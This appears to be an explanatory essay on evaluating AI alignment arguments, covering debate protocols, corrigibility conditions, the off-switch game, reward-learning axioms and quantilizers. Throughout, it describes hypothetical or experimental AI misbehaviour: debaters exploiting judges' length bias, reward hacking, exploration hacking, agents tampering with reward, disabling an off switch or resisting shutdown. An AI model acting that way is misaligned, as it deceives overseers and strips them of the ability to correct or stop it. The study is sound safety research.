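If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, overturning that majority would take serious flaws in a quarter of the favourable studies, or one sixth of all the studies. Striking out a random quarter of the favourable studies gives each a 1 in 4 chance of removal and always overturns the majority, so ρ = 4. An argument in which all ten parts must hold is more fragile. Striking out one part at random gives each a 1 in 10 chance of removal and always defeats the argument, so ρ = 10.

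The difference affects how much Alice earns for honesty. With *d* levels of division, the theorem guarantees her an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where the last round is worth up to 1 point. At four levels, this minimum is about 0.001 points for ρ = 4 and 0.00001 for ρ = 10. If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true answer, the protocol rejects them because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation. They define safety as a dishonest Alice being unable to profit, which does not depend on stability.

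A revision dated July 2026 reports that an earlier preprint of the proof had an error in its main theorem, caused by how the preprint defined stability. Three of the authors found and fixed the error. Barnes, commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post announcing the result, praised the formal work but did not think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The disagreement has practical consequences because *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) depends on a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments.

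### What the experiments have found

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, with 507 people in all, on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Judges picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single AI argued for one answer and took the judge's questions, accuracy did not improve.

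That is a real gain, and it supports the original proposal. But the judges were choosing between two statements, so guessing would have scored 50%, and after a debate they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. Carro and colleagues also let groups of judges discuss their answers. In groups of similar judges, those with a correct minority view changed their answers more often than those with a wrong minority view. In diverse groups, the pattern reversed.

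In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater's argument exploited a bias, such as a preference for longer answers. Judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies sided with that debater in 2 of 8 cases, while the other judges did so in 119 of 188 (63%). Eight cases are too few to show that looking for inconsistencies protects people, but the other judges' results suggest that judges often miss this kind of manipulation.

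The 2018 proposal was to train models through debate, but until recently most experiments only ran debates between models that were already trained. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so rewards rose while accuracy fell. Adding a critic, trained to argue that each solution was wrong, kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without the critic and training on the correct answers.

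Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of the critic's critiques to get this result. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long answers. They think training with debate will probably lead to this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the players. They could see it happening because maths problems have answers to check against. A company using debate on questions without such answers might see only that the critic keeps winning.

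Other formats may suit some judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement together instead of competing. Compared with debate, this raised accuracy by 6.3% for the weakest judge and lowered it by 3.7% and 2.8% for stronger ones.

These results make it more believable that debate helps, and they show how much the outcome depends on the judge and the rules. They have less bearing on obfuscated arguments, because a debater with three turns of 100 words has little room to hide a flaw among thousands of steps.

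### How confidence falls along a chain

Suppose the developers of the office assistant argue that debate will keep it from interfering with shutdown. They need the reviewer to notice interference, the judge to believe the reviewer, training to reward honesty as a result, and the habit to carry over from training to real jobs. Say that the full argument has ten steps, each 95% likely to hold, and that the steps are independent. The probability that all ten hold is

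0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

A reader who agrees with each of the argument's ten steps may feel 95% sure of the whole argument. That confidence is justified only if each step is about 99.5% likely.

| Probability of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Steps in a real argument are seldom independent. If they tend to hold or fail together, multiplying their 95% probabilities underestimates the chance that the whole argument holds. For example, several steps might depend mainly on whether the judge is competent, and be nearly certain if it is. In the extreme case, where all ten steps hold or fail together, the whole argument is 95% likely to hold.

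Making one step more likely to hold can also make another less likely. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained, for example, needed enough words to explain a flaw but few enough that they could not exploit the judge's preference for length. At worst, ten steps that each have a 5% chance of failing would never fail together, which leaves the argument only 50% likely to hold. Ten estimates of 95% are therefore compatible with a probability anywhere from 50% to 95% that the whole argument holds.

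The way to allow for dependence is to ask how likely each step is if all the earlier ones hold:

P(all hold) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

This calculation is easy to misuse. Anyone can make an argument look weak by splitting it into 50 steps and assigning each a 95% probability, even the steps nobody doubts. The result is also only the probability that this argument holds, and its conclusion could be true for another reason. For example, the assistant could leave the shutdown channel alone because it never learns that the channel exists.

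### Can people tell a good argument from a bad one?

The builder and breaker game works only if people can tell who has won. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks that evaluating an alignment proposal is easier than coming up with one. If evaluation were not easier, he argues, people would be in serious trouble anyway, because whoever found a good proposal would struggle to convince anyone else to use it.

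Critics reply that convincing people is more likely to be too easy than too hard. Informal arguments often look good but contain hidden flaws, as the history of philosophy shows. Formalizing the argument is hard and solves only part of the problem, because someone still has to argue informally that the formal terms match what people care about. And if everyone agrees to keep looking for flaws in both the argument and the objections to it, it is unclear when they may stop and switch the system on.

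Both sides appeal to cryptography. A defender of Leike's view can say that spotting a good cipher is easier than inventing one, and that understanding an attack is easier than discovering it. A critic can answer that researchers spent far more effort learning what makes a cipher good than designing AES, the standard cipher that protects much of the world's data, and that nobody has yet proved AES secure. The critic's point is stronger in a young field such as alignment, where people are still learning what to look for.

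In a 2025 essay on whether AI systems could do alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates fields by how people check the work. In some, they can watch a number improve. In ordinary science they also have to interpret results, but experiments and mathematics help settle disagreements, and the human record is fairly good. In what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue. Disagreements there last much longer, and he considers the human record weak.

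Carlsmith counts the original debate proposal as conceptual research, because people had to judge it before they could test it properly. He also distinguishes checking a piece of work from checking the process that produced it. A reader who cannot follow every step of a colleague's argument may still know that the colleague is honest and careful. The reader may not have that reassurance about an AI, which may have learned to write whatever earns approval.

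Carlsmith's answer is to use experiments wherever possible. Researchers can test methods of evaluation, including debate, on questions with known answers, then apply the methods that work to questions without known answers. They still have to judge that the two sets of questions are alike, and Carlsmith concedes that the evidence is hardest to get in fields like philosophy, where experts disagree on the right answers.

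The history of debate partly supports each side. People found the obfuscation problem within three years, which supports Leike. But they found it by holding debates, after a theorem had made the idea look powerful, and the theorem behind the later repair also needed correcting. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote both papers, warns that people "love to be optimistic" about new safety schemes. He is particularly worried about this at organisations that plan to have AI do safety research under human supervision.

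### Where arguments are most useful

A conceptual argument can expose a failure before anyone builds the system, and with very little effort. If the developers of the office assistant claimed that a reviewer will catch any interference, the story of the 10,000 lines is enough reason to withdraw that claim.

They can also use it to decide what to test. They could plant a setting that delays shutdown messages in files of 10, 1,000 and 10,000 lines, tell the reviewer that one line is harmful, and record how often it finds the line. If the reviewer succeeds in the short files and fails in the long ones, the developers will know roughly how large a change they can let the assistant make at once. A random sample of office work would probably never have included this case.

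Applying a formal result to the world requires an argument. The theorem about prover-estimator debate uses 𝒪 to represent human judgement, and counts an answer as correct if it agrees with 𝒪. Suppose the company's staff consistently trust any change with a long, polite explanation. The theorem would still be true with their judgement in place of 𝒪, and training could then produce an assistant that writes long, polite explanations for harmful changes. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, lists systematic human error among the open problems for debate, along with exploration hacking, in which a debater withholds its best answers so that training cannot reinforce them. Before the developers apply the theorem to their office, they have to argue that the staff's judgement is good enough to stand in for 𝒪, and the proof does not provide that argument.

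## Choosing axioms and defending them

The theorem about debate takes the staff's judgement as its standard of correctness. That is an axiom about people, and the developers can test it by checking some of the staff's judgements. The requirement that the assistant never lower the chance of a shutdown instruction getting through is also an axiom, but no observation could show it to be false. If the assistant mutes its notifications, it breaks the requirement, and the company may want the requirement even more as a result.

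A requirement needs reasons for wanting it, and a factual assumption needs evidence that it is true. The assumption may be about people ("staff notice a wrong order"), agents ("the assistant does whatever it expects to earn the most reward") or the rest of the world ("no outsider can forge a signature"). Some sentences, such as "the assistant acts rationally", can serve as either a requirement or an assumption. Developers have to say why anyone would want it if they adopt it as a requirement, and show that trained models behave that way if they use it to predict what the assistant will do.

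### The five conditions for corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out five conditions for corrigibility, which Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates. For the office assistant they come to this:

1. It shuts down when staff send the instruction.
2. It does nothing to stop staff from sending the instruction.
3. It does not send itself the instruction or get staff to send it.
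4. Any agent that it builds or starts also obeys shutdown instructions.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its intended goal as usual.

The fifth condition is there because a program that never does anything would meet the other four.

People usually defend a list like this with judgements about cases. They describe a situation, work out what the conditions imply, and compare that with what they think should happen. If the two conflict, they revise a condition or reconsider the judgement. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the point at which principles and judgements agree.

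Specific cases are good for finding missing conditions. Thornley's shutdown problem has three requirements: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An assistant that hands its job to a second agent and then stops as instructed arguably meets all three, but most people would say that the staff had not stopped the job. That is a reason to include the fourth condition. The first condition also needs to specify whose instructions count. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) imagines a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and says it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

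This defence is weaker where people's judgements differ. For example, the assistant that asks staff to switch it off because it has been paying forged invoices breaks the third condition, but Thorstad, unlike Thornley, thinks it may be right to ask. People also judge only the cases they think of, and a capable agent may have options that none of them considered.

### Can an agent meet all five?

A list can fit every case that people have considered and still ask for something impossible. Nayebi proves that no agent of a common kind can meet all five conditions throughout a certain class of problems. The agent maximises a single stream of reward, in which later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Each problem in the class has three special features:

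- Shutting down earns the agent zero reward from then on.
- The agent can tamper with its reward, which fixes every later reward at more than twice the highest ordinary one.
- Some states that people consider catastrophic earn the agent a positive reward.

Suppose the highest ordinary reward is 1 per step and each step's reward counts 90% as much as the one before. Ordinary work is then worth at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. Shutting down is worth 0, so the agent resists it whenever continuing is worth more than 0. If tampering gives a reward of 3 per step, it is worth 30, and the agent prefers it to ordinary work. To finish the proof, Nayebi adds a large reward that the agent can reach only by passing through a catastrophe. The agent violates the second and fifth conditions.

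Raising the reward for good behaviour doesn't help, because the class always includes a problem in which tampering yields more than twice as much reward. The proof shows that the five conditions conflict with a further axiom, that the agent maximises one reward stream, in problems where it can tamper with that stream. It doesn't show that the five conditions contradict one another. If the developers can show that the assistant can't reach its reward signal, the tampering step no longer applies to it.

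Nayebi proposes a different solution, with separate scores for deference, access to the switch, honesty, low impact and the task, weighted so that safety outweighs the task. However, the weighted scores still add up to one number, and Nayebi first proves that the design works in a one-step game that has no tampering action.

### Is meeting them enough?

An agent could also meet the conditions without benefiting anyone. Nayebi uses two small examples to show that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. In the first, carrying out the agent's proposal is worth −2 to the person and shutting down is worth −1. The agent always waits for approval and tells the truth, but the person approves everything and ends up with −2. In the second, the action is worth slightly more than zero and shutting down is worth zero. The agent disables its off switch and acts, so the person benefits even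 though nobody can correct the agent.

The person in the first example could have halved the loss by paying attention. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi also assumes that the person stops the agent whenever stopping looks better and that shutting down does no harm on average. Both assumptions come from *Human Control* (2023), which defines a variant of corrigibility called shutdown instructability and shows that it avoids harm to the user. Neither assumption is about how the agent behaves. If the office staff approve every order without reading it, an assistant that meets all five conditions will still place every bad order it proposes.

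### When it pays to wait for a person

The off-switch game shows how much can depend on an assumption about people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when an agent would leave its off switch alone without a special rule requiring it to. In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure how good the action would be.

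Suppose the office assistant is considering a bulk order that is worth +10 to the company with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Ordering at once is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

Switching itself off is worth 0. If the assistant waits, a staff member who judges correctly with probability *p* will approve a good order with probability *p* and a bad one with probability 1 − *p*. Waiting is therefore worth

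0.7 × 10*p* − 0.3 × 20(1 − *p*) = 13*p* − 6.

This is more than 1 when *p* is above 7/13, or about 0.54. Even a staff member who does slightly better than a coin toss is worth waiting for, because a bad order costs so much.

Now suppose the assistant is 99% sure that the order is good. Ordering at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 10.1*p* − 0.2, so waiting is better only when *p* is above 0.98.

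| Assistant's confidence | Order at once | Wait, *p* = 0.6 | Wait, *p* = 0.9 | Wait, *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 7 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 5.86 | 8.89 | 9.9 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person always chooses correctly. They also prove that if the agent is certain what the action is worth, waiting is best only if the person never makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when the person is fallible, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Designers can't simply make the agent as uncertain as possible, because then it couldn't tell which actions are worth proposing.

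The company can measure *p*. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, human judges picked the true statement 57.6% of the time after a debate. That rate is just high enough for the assistant that is 70% sure and far too low for the one that is 99% sure. Staff checking familiar orders may do much better. To show with 95% confidence that a staff member is right more than 98% of the time, the company would need to see about 149 correct judgements in a row.

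A single accuracy figure can also mislead. Suppose a staff member approves 95% of good orders but catches only 40% of bad ones. Overall accuracy is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 40%, or 78.5%, for which the formula gives a value of 4.2. The true value of waiting is 0.7 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.6 × 20, or about 3, because most of this person's mistakes are approvals of bad orders, which lose 20 each.

Measuring *p* does not test the game's other assumptions, such as that the person knows what the action is worth. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), where each side has private information, the AI sometimes avoids shutdown even though the person is perfectly rational. For example, staff who see only the size of a payment might sensibly stop every large one. An assistant that has also seen proof that an invoice is genuine would then serve the company better by paying without asking. Letting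 the two sides communicate does not reliably fix this, and limited communication can even make the AI defer less.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, which is that the agent in their game can learn about its objective only from the person. If the assistant could disable the switch, find out for certain whether the order was good and then decide, its expected payoff would be 7, which is higher than it would get by waiting for a person who ever makes mistakes.

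Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assumed that beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve, and they used a particular formula for human error in which more serious mistakes are rarer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises both assumptions as unrealistic and gives a more general analysis. The simplifications do little harm to the original purpose, which was to show a general tendency with a simple model. They would matter if someone used the game to set a threshold for a real assistant.

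### When the agent's reward is wrong

An agent can be too confident. If the assistant is 99% sure that an order is good when the chance is really 70%, it will order at once rather than wait for a staff member who is right 90% of the time to check it. The assistant expects a payoff of 9.7, but the company gets 1 on average, compared with 5.7 if the assistant had waited.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a worse error. (The off-switch game is based on CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine serves a person whose reward it has to infer.) A safe action is worth 1 to the person. A risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. But in 10% of cases a programmer has flipped a sign, so the agent counts the −50 as +54. The agent is still uncertain, as it should be under the off-switch argument,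 but it now believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so nothing the person says can make it choose the safe one.

The flipped sign and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, for an average loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. The person can gain at most 2, so the expected result is a loss whatever they do. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't change this, because the faulty agent expects to do better by ignoring it.

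Carey then tries several repairs:

- If the designers hard-code the agent to obey a shutdown instruction, the person can order the safe action and shut the agent down if it does anything else. This earns 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But it fails if the agent can avoid the situation in which the instruction works.
- If the agent earns a large reward for shutting down, a correctly programmed agent shuts down too. The person gets nothing, and the agent breaks the third corrigibility condition.
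- If shutting down earns exactly what the agent would have expected from carrying on, its behaviour depends on trivial costs. It stays within reach of the switch if avoiding the switch costs a little, and avoids the switch if that pays a little, which breaks the second condition.

Carey chose these numbers, so they show what can happen rather than how often it will. A broader and more serious objection is that people need a shutdown button most when other safeguards have failed, which is when the reward is least likely to be correctly specified. Carey would rather rely on the weaker assumption that one small module, simple enough to verify, is working and can override everything else. The office assistant's signature checker could be part of such a module, but the developers would still have to show that the assistant has no incentive to remove or bypass it.

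### Axioms of rational choice

Arguments about what a capable AI would do often start from axioms of rational choice. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that a capable agent with a settled goal gains from weakening people's power to override it, even if the goal is benevolent. The argument assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and complete (given any two outcomes, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them).

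The usual defence of such axioms is a theorem that anyone who violates them does badly by their own standards. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and will pay $1 for each swap it prefers. If it starts with A, a trader can sell it B, then C, then A again. The agent ends up with A and $3 less, which is a loss by its own standards whatever its goals are.

That is a good argument against circular preferences, provided somebody offers those trades and the agent accepts each one without looking ahead. It is less effective against incomplete preferences. An agent with no preference between A and B could swap A for B and then B for a slightly worse version of A, but it can avoid this loss by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. The theorem gives the agent a reason to satisfy the axioms, but it doesn't show that a trained model satisfies them or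 that people should want it to.

Some designers deliberately break one of these axioms. Clark says that the argument depends on the axioms and doesn't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences, like the one in Thornley's shutdown proposal. A designer who wants the assistant to have no preference about when staff shut it down may therefore see breaking the axiom as an advantage. To defend that choice, the designer would have to show that the agent still does its job well and that training can produce such preferences.

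A bolder defence claims that nobody can deny the axiom without contradicting themselves. A person who says "Nobody ever says anything", for example, refutes the claim by making it. This defence works for a few very thin statements, such as "Something exists", but it is hard to derive from them anything about how an AI should behave. Someone might argue that critics of honesty expect to be believed when they speak against it, and so have already accepted honesty. A critic can reply, "I expect you to believe me now, which doesn't commit me to telling the truth tomorrow." A long derivation from undeniable axioms has to introduce an "ought" at some step, and the author has to defend that step separately. Even a successful derivation would not stop an AI system from contradicting itself and carrying on working.

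### Voting axioms and reward learning

The developers can also check whether the methods they already use satisfy an axiom. Many language models are trained partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score, to those comparisons. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. When people disagree, the reward model has to combine their preferences, much as an election does. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, therefore tested the standard method against two axioms from voting theory:

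- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher reward.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, and the reward model can express that ranking, the method produces it.

They proved that the standard method can violate both when the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of an answer's features. (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the proof contains an incorrect value, which can be corrected.)

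In an invented example along the same lines, four answers differ in detail and warmth. Two voters like detail and give warmth three times as much weight as detail. The third voter dislikes detail and doesn't care about warmth. The last column shows the reward that the standard method produces from all three voters' comparisons.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Score from each of two voters | Score from the third voter | Fitted reward |
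|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.87 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.53 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

All three voters prefer D to C, but the fitted reward is higher for C. The method chooses the weights that minimize the total penalty for disagreeing with voters, and the voters' large disputes over A and B mostly determine those weights. C and D are nearly identical, so misordering them adds almost nothing to the penalty.

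The reversal in this example is tiny, and Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. But violations also occur with real preferences. On a dataset that records each person's choices, Nasipuri and colleagues' method produced a linear reward with 16.12% fewer violations than the standard one.

A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for some small neural networks. They show that it holds for linear rewards in an idealised setting, where the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly and all the differences are the same size, but majority consistency can fail even then. Ge and colleagues instead use a different method, a rule that favours answers that win the most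 head-to-head majority votes and considers only rankings that the reward model can express and that respect every unanimous preference. This rule satisfies both axioms, assuming that a linear reward could express each voter's own ranking.

When a method fails such a check, the axiom may be at fault. Pareto optimality is easy to defend by cases, because it is hard to think of a good reason to overrule everyone. But Hollender and Kraiczy point out that unanimity becomes unlikely with many raters, so the axiom may seldom apply. They think it matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Majority consistency is harder to defend. If 51 people slightly prefer an answer that would seriously harm the other 49, many would say the majority should lose.

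The choice between the standard method and the voting axioms also depends on why people disagree. Ge and colleagues explain that the standard method suits people who are all trying to judge the same truth and sometimes misjudge it, while the axioms suit people whose values differ. The developers could look for evidence of which kind of disagreement they have, for example by giving raters more time and information and seeing whether they disagree less.

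### Surviving attack

Nobody can measure how well an assumption will hold up against attacks that haven't been invented yet. Cryptographers face this problem with every cipher, so they publish their designs and invite others to break them. People have more reason to trust an assumption as more skilled attackers try to break it and fail.

That trust was badly misplaced in the case of SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys that was meant to withstand even quantum computers. Cryptographers had studied its underlying design since 2011, and in July 2022 the US standards agency NIST advanced it to the fourth round of a competition to choose new standards. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary computer. The attack relied on a theorem in pure mathematics from 1997.

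For eleven years, the people attacking SIKE overlooked a published result. They shared a blind spot, like the reviewers in the earlier calculation. The assumption that failed was also narrower than it might have seemed, because the attack used extra information that SIKE published about its secret. Related schemes that did not publish this information survived. A long record of failed attacks on a general problem is therefore weaker evidence for the security of a particular scheme that gives attackers more information.

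Cryptography is close to the best case for this kind of defence. The designers state exactly what an attacker would have to do, anyone can check a claimed break, and a successful attacker becomes famous. Few assumptions in alignment have been tested nearly as thoroughly. The office assistant's developers can choose a signature scheme that experts have tried and failed to break for decades, so they have good grounds to assume that no outsider will forge an instruction. They have no such record for the assumption that staff will notice a bad order. They could start building one by paying people to try to slip bad orders past the staff and recording how many get through.

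## Reading a proof: what has been proved about what

Paying people to slip bad orders past the office staff would show how often the staff miss one. A proof can take that figure as an assumption and show what follows from it. But readers often credit a proof with a broader conclusion than it has, and five questions help to prevent that:

1. What exactly does the theorem conclude? The abstract may describe something broader.
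2. What is the theorem about? It could be an idealised agent that always finds the best action, or it could be a trained network.
3. What does it assume? Definitions and the rules of a game can contain assumptions too.
4. How large are the constants? A vacuous bound is too loose to rule out anything of interest, such as a failure probability of at most 1.
5. Who or what checked the derivation? The early preprint on prover-estimator debate had an error in its main theorem. Proof assistants such as Lean, which are programs that check a proof step by step, catch invalid steps. They can't tell whether the formal statement means what its readers think it means.

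### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) is good practice in reading proofs because its proof takes one line. Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, was addressing the problem that an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action may do harm that the score leaves out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the post that announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market, even if that causes a crash.

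A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a careful person, would take each action. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of them at random in proportion to the trusted probabilities.

Write *P(a)* for the trusted probability of action *a* and *Q(a)* for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The actions it keeps have a total probability of *q*, so it has to divide each by *q* to make them add up to 1. The other actions get zero. Either way, *Q(a)* ≤ *P(a)*/*q*. If each action has a cost *c(a)* that is never negative, then

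Σ *Q(a)* *c(a)* ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *P(a)* *c(a)*.

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/*q* times what it would be under the trusted distribution.

Suppose the office assistant picks bulk orders from those that the company's careful buyers would place. One such order in 1,000 does damage, which counts as a cost of 1, so the base cost is 0.001. With *q* = 0.01, the expected cost is at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. It reaches 0.1 if every damaging order scores in the top 1%, because damaging orders then make up a tenth of that group. That could easily happen, because a score based on price will favour a supplier who is cheap for a bad reason. With *q* = 0.001, the bound is 1, which is vacuous because no order has a cost above 1.

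Taylor also proved that quantilizing gives the highest expected score possible under the same restriction, as *when to use quantilization* explains. The restriction is that no action may become more than a certain number of times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution.

The proof is correct, but its guarantee depends on the trusted distribution. To show with 95% confidence that the base cost is at most 0.001, the developers would need about 3,000 past orders without a damaging one. To guarantee 0.001 after quantilizing, they would need a base cost of at most 0.00001, and showing that takes about 300,000 such orders. If they instead sample from a model trained to imitate the buyers, they have to trust the model's distribution, including any strange orders that no buyer would place.

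The costs also have to be non-negative. Suppose 99 orders in 100 save $1 and the other one costs $99. The average cost is zero, so the formula would give an upper bound of zero. If the expensive order has the highest score, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 loses $99 every time.

An action must also do the same amount of harm whoever takes it. An order that is harmless when a buyer places it once a month might empty a supplier's warehouse when the assistant places it 1,000 times a day.

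Finally, the bound covers only one choice. If the assistant quantilizes five orders in a row with *q* = 0.1, a particular sequence can become 10⁵ times as likely as it would be if buyers placed the orders. If buyers would produce a harmful combination once in 100,000 sequences, the bound on its probability is therefore 1. The developers could quantilize over whole sequences instead, but they would need evidence about how often the buyers' sequences do harm.

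### Nayebi's five scores

Nayebi's design for a corrigible agent is more ambitious. It uses the off-switch game again, except that the assistant also sends a message and neither side sees the whole situation. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five scores. The weights here are invented, but they meet the theorem's conditions.

| Score | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching off without asking | 16 |
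| Access to the switch | 0, or as low as −1 for changing the chance that the switch works | 10 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | 8 |
| Low impact | 0, or between −0.5 and −1 for changing how achievable other goals are | 6 |
| Task | Between −1 and +1 | 1 |

The proof compares the best total the assistant can get if it fails in a given way with the worst total it can get if it doesn't. In the second and third rows below, the assistant waits, and in the third it also tells the truth.

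| Failure | Best total with it | Worst total without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting or switching off without asking | −16 + 8 + 1 = −7 | 16 − 8 − 6 − 1 = 1 | 8 |
| Lying | 16 − 8 + 1 = 9 | 16 + 8 − 6 − 1 = 17 | 8 |
| Avoidable impact | 16 + 8 − 3 + 1 = 22 | 16 + 8 − 1 = 23 | 1 |

Every gap is positive, so an assistant that maximises the total always waits, never lies and has no avoidable impact. This holds no matter how unreliable the person is, and even if the assistant is 99% sure that an order is good.

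Some of this comes from the setup rather than the proof. The assistant waits because its designer awards 16 points for waiting, and the proof shows that nothing else in the sum can outweigh them. The person's decision then takes effect under the rules of the game, so the theorem doesn't show that an assistant will accept a refusal after asking for approval. In the office, the software around the assistant would have to enforce the refusal.

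The low-impact step also assumes that the assistant always has a truthful message available with no measured impact, and that any measured impact carries a penalty of at least 0.5. If the smallest penalty were 0.01, the third gap would be negative (0.06 − 2) and the proof would fail. Nayebi suggests rounding small impacts up or ignoring those below a threshold. Rounding up to 0.5 would make the assistant treat trivial side effects as serious, and a threshold would let it cause many small ones without penalty.

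### When the scores are slightly wrong

A trained assistant will neither have exactly the right scores nor maximise them perfectly. Nayebi therefore defines two errors. The control error is the largest amount by which any other way of behaving would improve on the assistant's average total. The model error is the largest difference, on any history, between the learned total and the intended one. A history records one round of the game, including the true situation, what each side saw and what each side did.

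The gaps turn these errors into a probability of failure. If the assistant acts without asking with probability *P*, it gives up at least 8*P* points on average, so a small shortfall means a small *P*. Adding up the three kinds of failure gives

*C* = 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/1 = 1.25,

and the theorem is

P(failure) ≤ *C* × (control error + 4 × model error).

| Control error | Model error | Combined error | Bound on failure |
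|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.25 (vacuous) |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0625 |
| 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 0.001 |

To guarantee a failure probability below 0.001, the combined error has to be below 0.0008. If all of it were model error, the learned total could be wrong by at most 0.0002 on a scale from −41 to 25, or about three millionths of the range. Multiplying all the weights by 1,000 would widen the gaps, but it would magnify any mistakes in the five scores by the same factor.

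The bound is looser than it needs to be. Nayebi measures the control error by the intended total, so the argument about giving up 8*P* points already bounds the failure probability by 1.25 times the control error, with no term for the model error. Developers couldn't use that version directly, because they can only observe how well the assistant does on the total it has learned. Converting from the learned total to the intended one adds twice the model error to the control error, rather than four times. With errors of 0.1 each, the bound becomes 1.25 × 0.3, or 0.375, instead of 0.625.

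A much bigger difficulty is that the theorem's bound uses the maximum model error over all histories, while Nayebi's abstract describes scores learned to a certain mean-squared error, which is an average. Suppose the learned total is exactly right on 999,999 histories in a million and 10 points too high on the last one, where a forged invoice arrives in Portuguese. The mean-squared error is only 0.0001, but the largest error is 10, so the bound is at least 1.25 × 40 = 50. A random sample of 10,000 histories would have a 99% chance of missing this error, and the assistant, which maximises the learned total, would favour whatever behaviour was scored too highly.

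Sampling can therefore refute a claim that the model error is small, but it cannot prove one. For that, the developers would need an argument that covers every history, perhaps one based on the structure of the scoring program.

### A guarantee over many rounds

Nayebi extends the result to an assistant that works through many rounds and can start other agents. This theorem has an extra condition. Failing now might improve the assistant's position later, so each gap has to be larger than anything the later rounds could contribute:

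gap > 2*M* × *γ*/(1 − *γ*).

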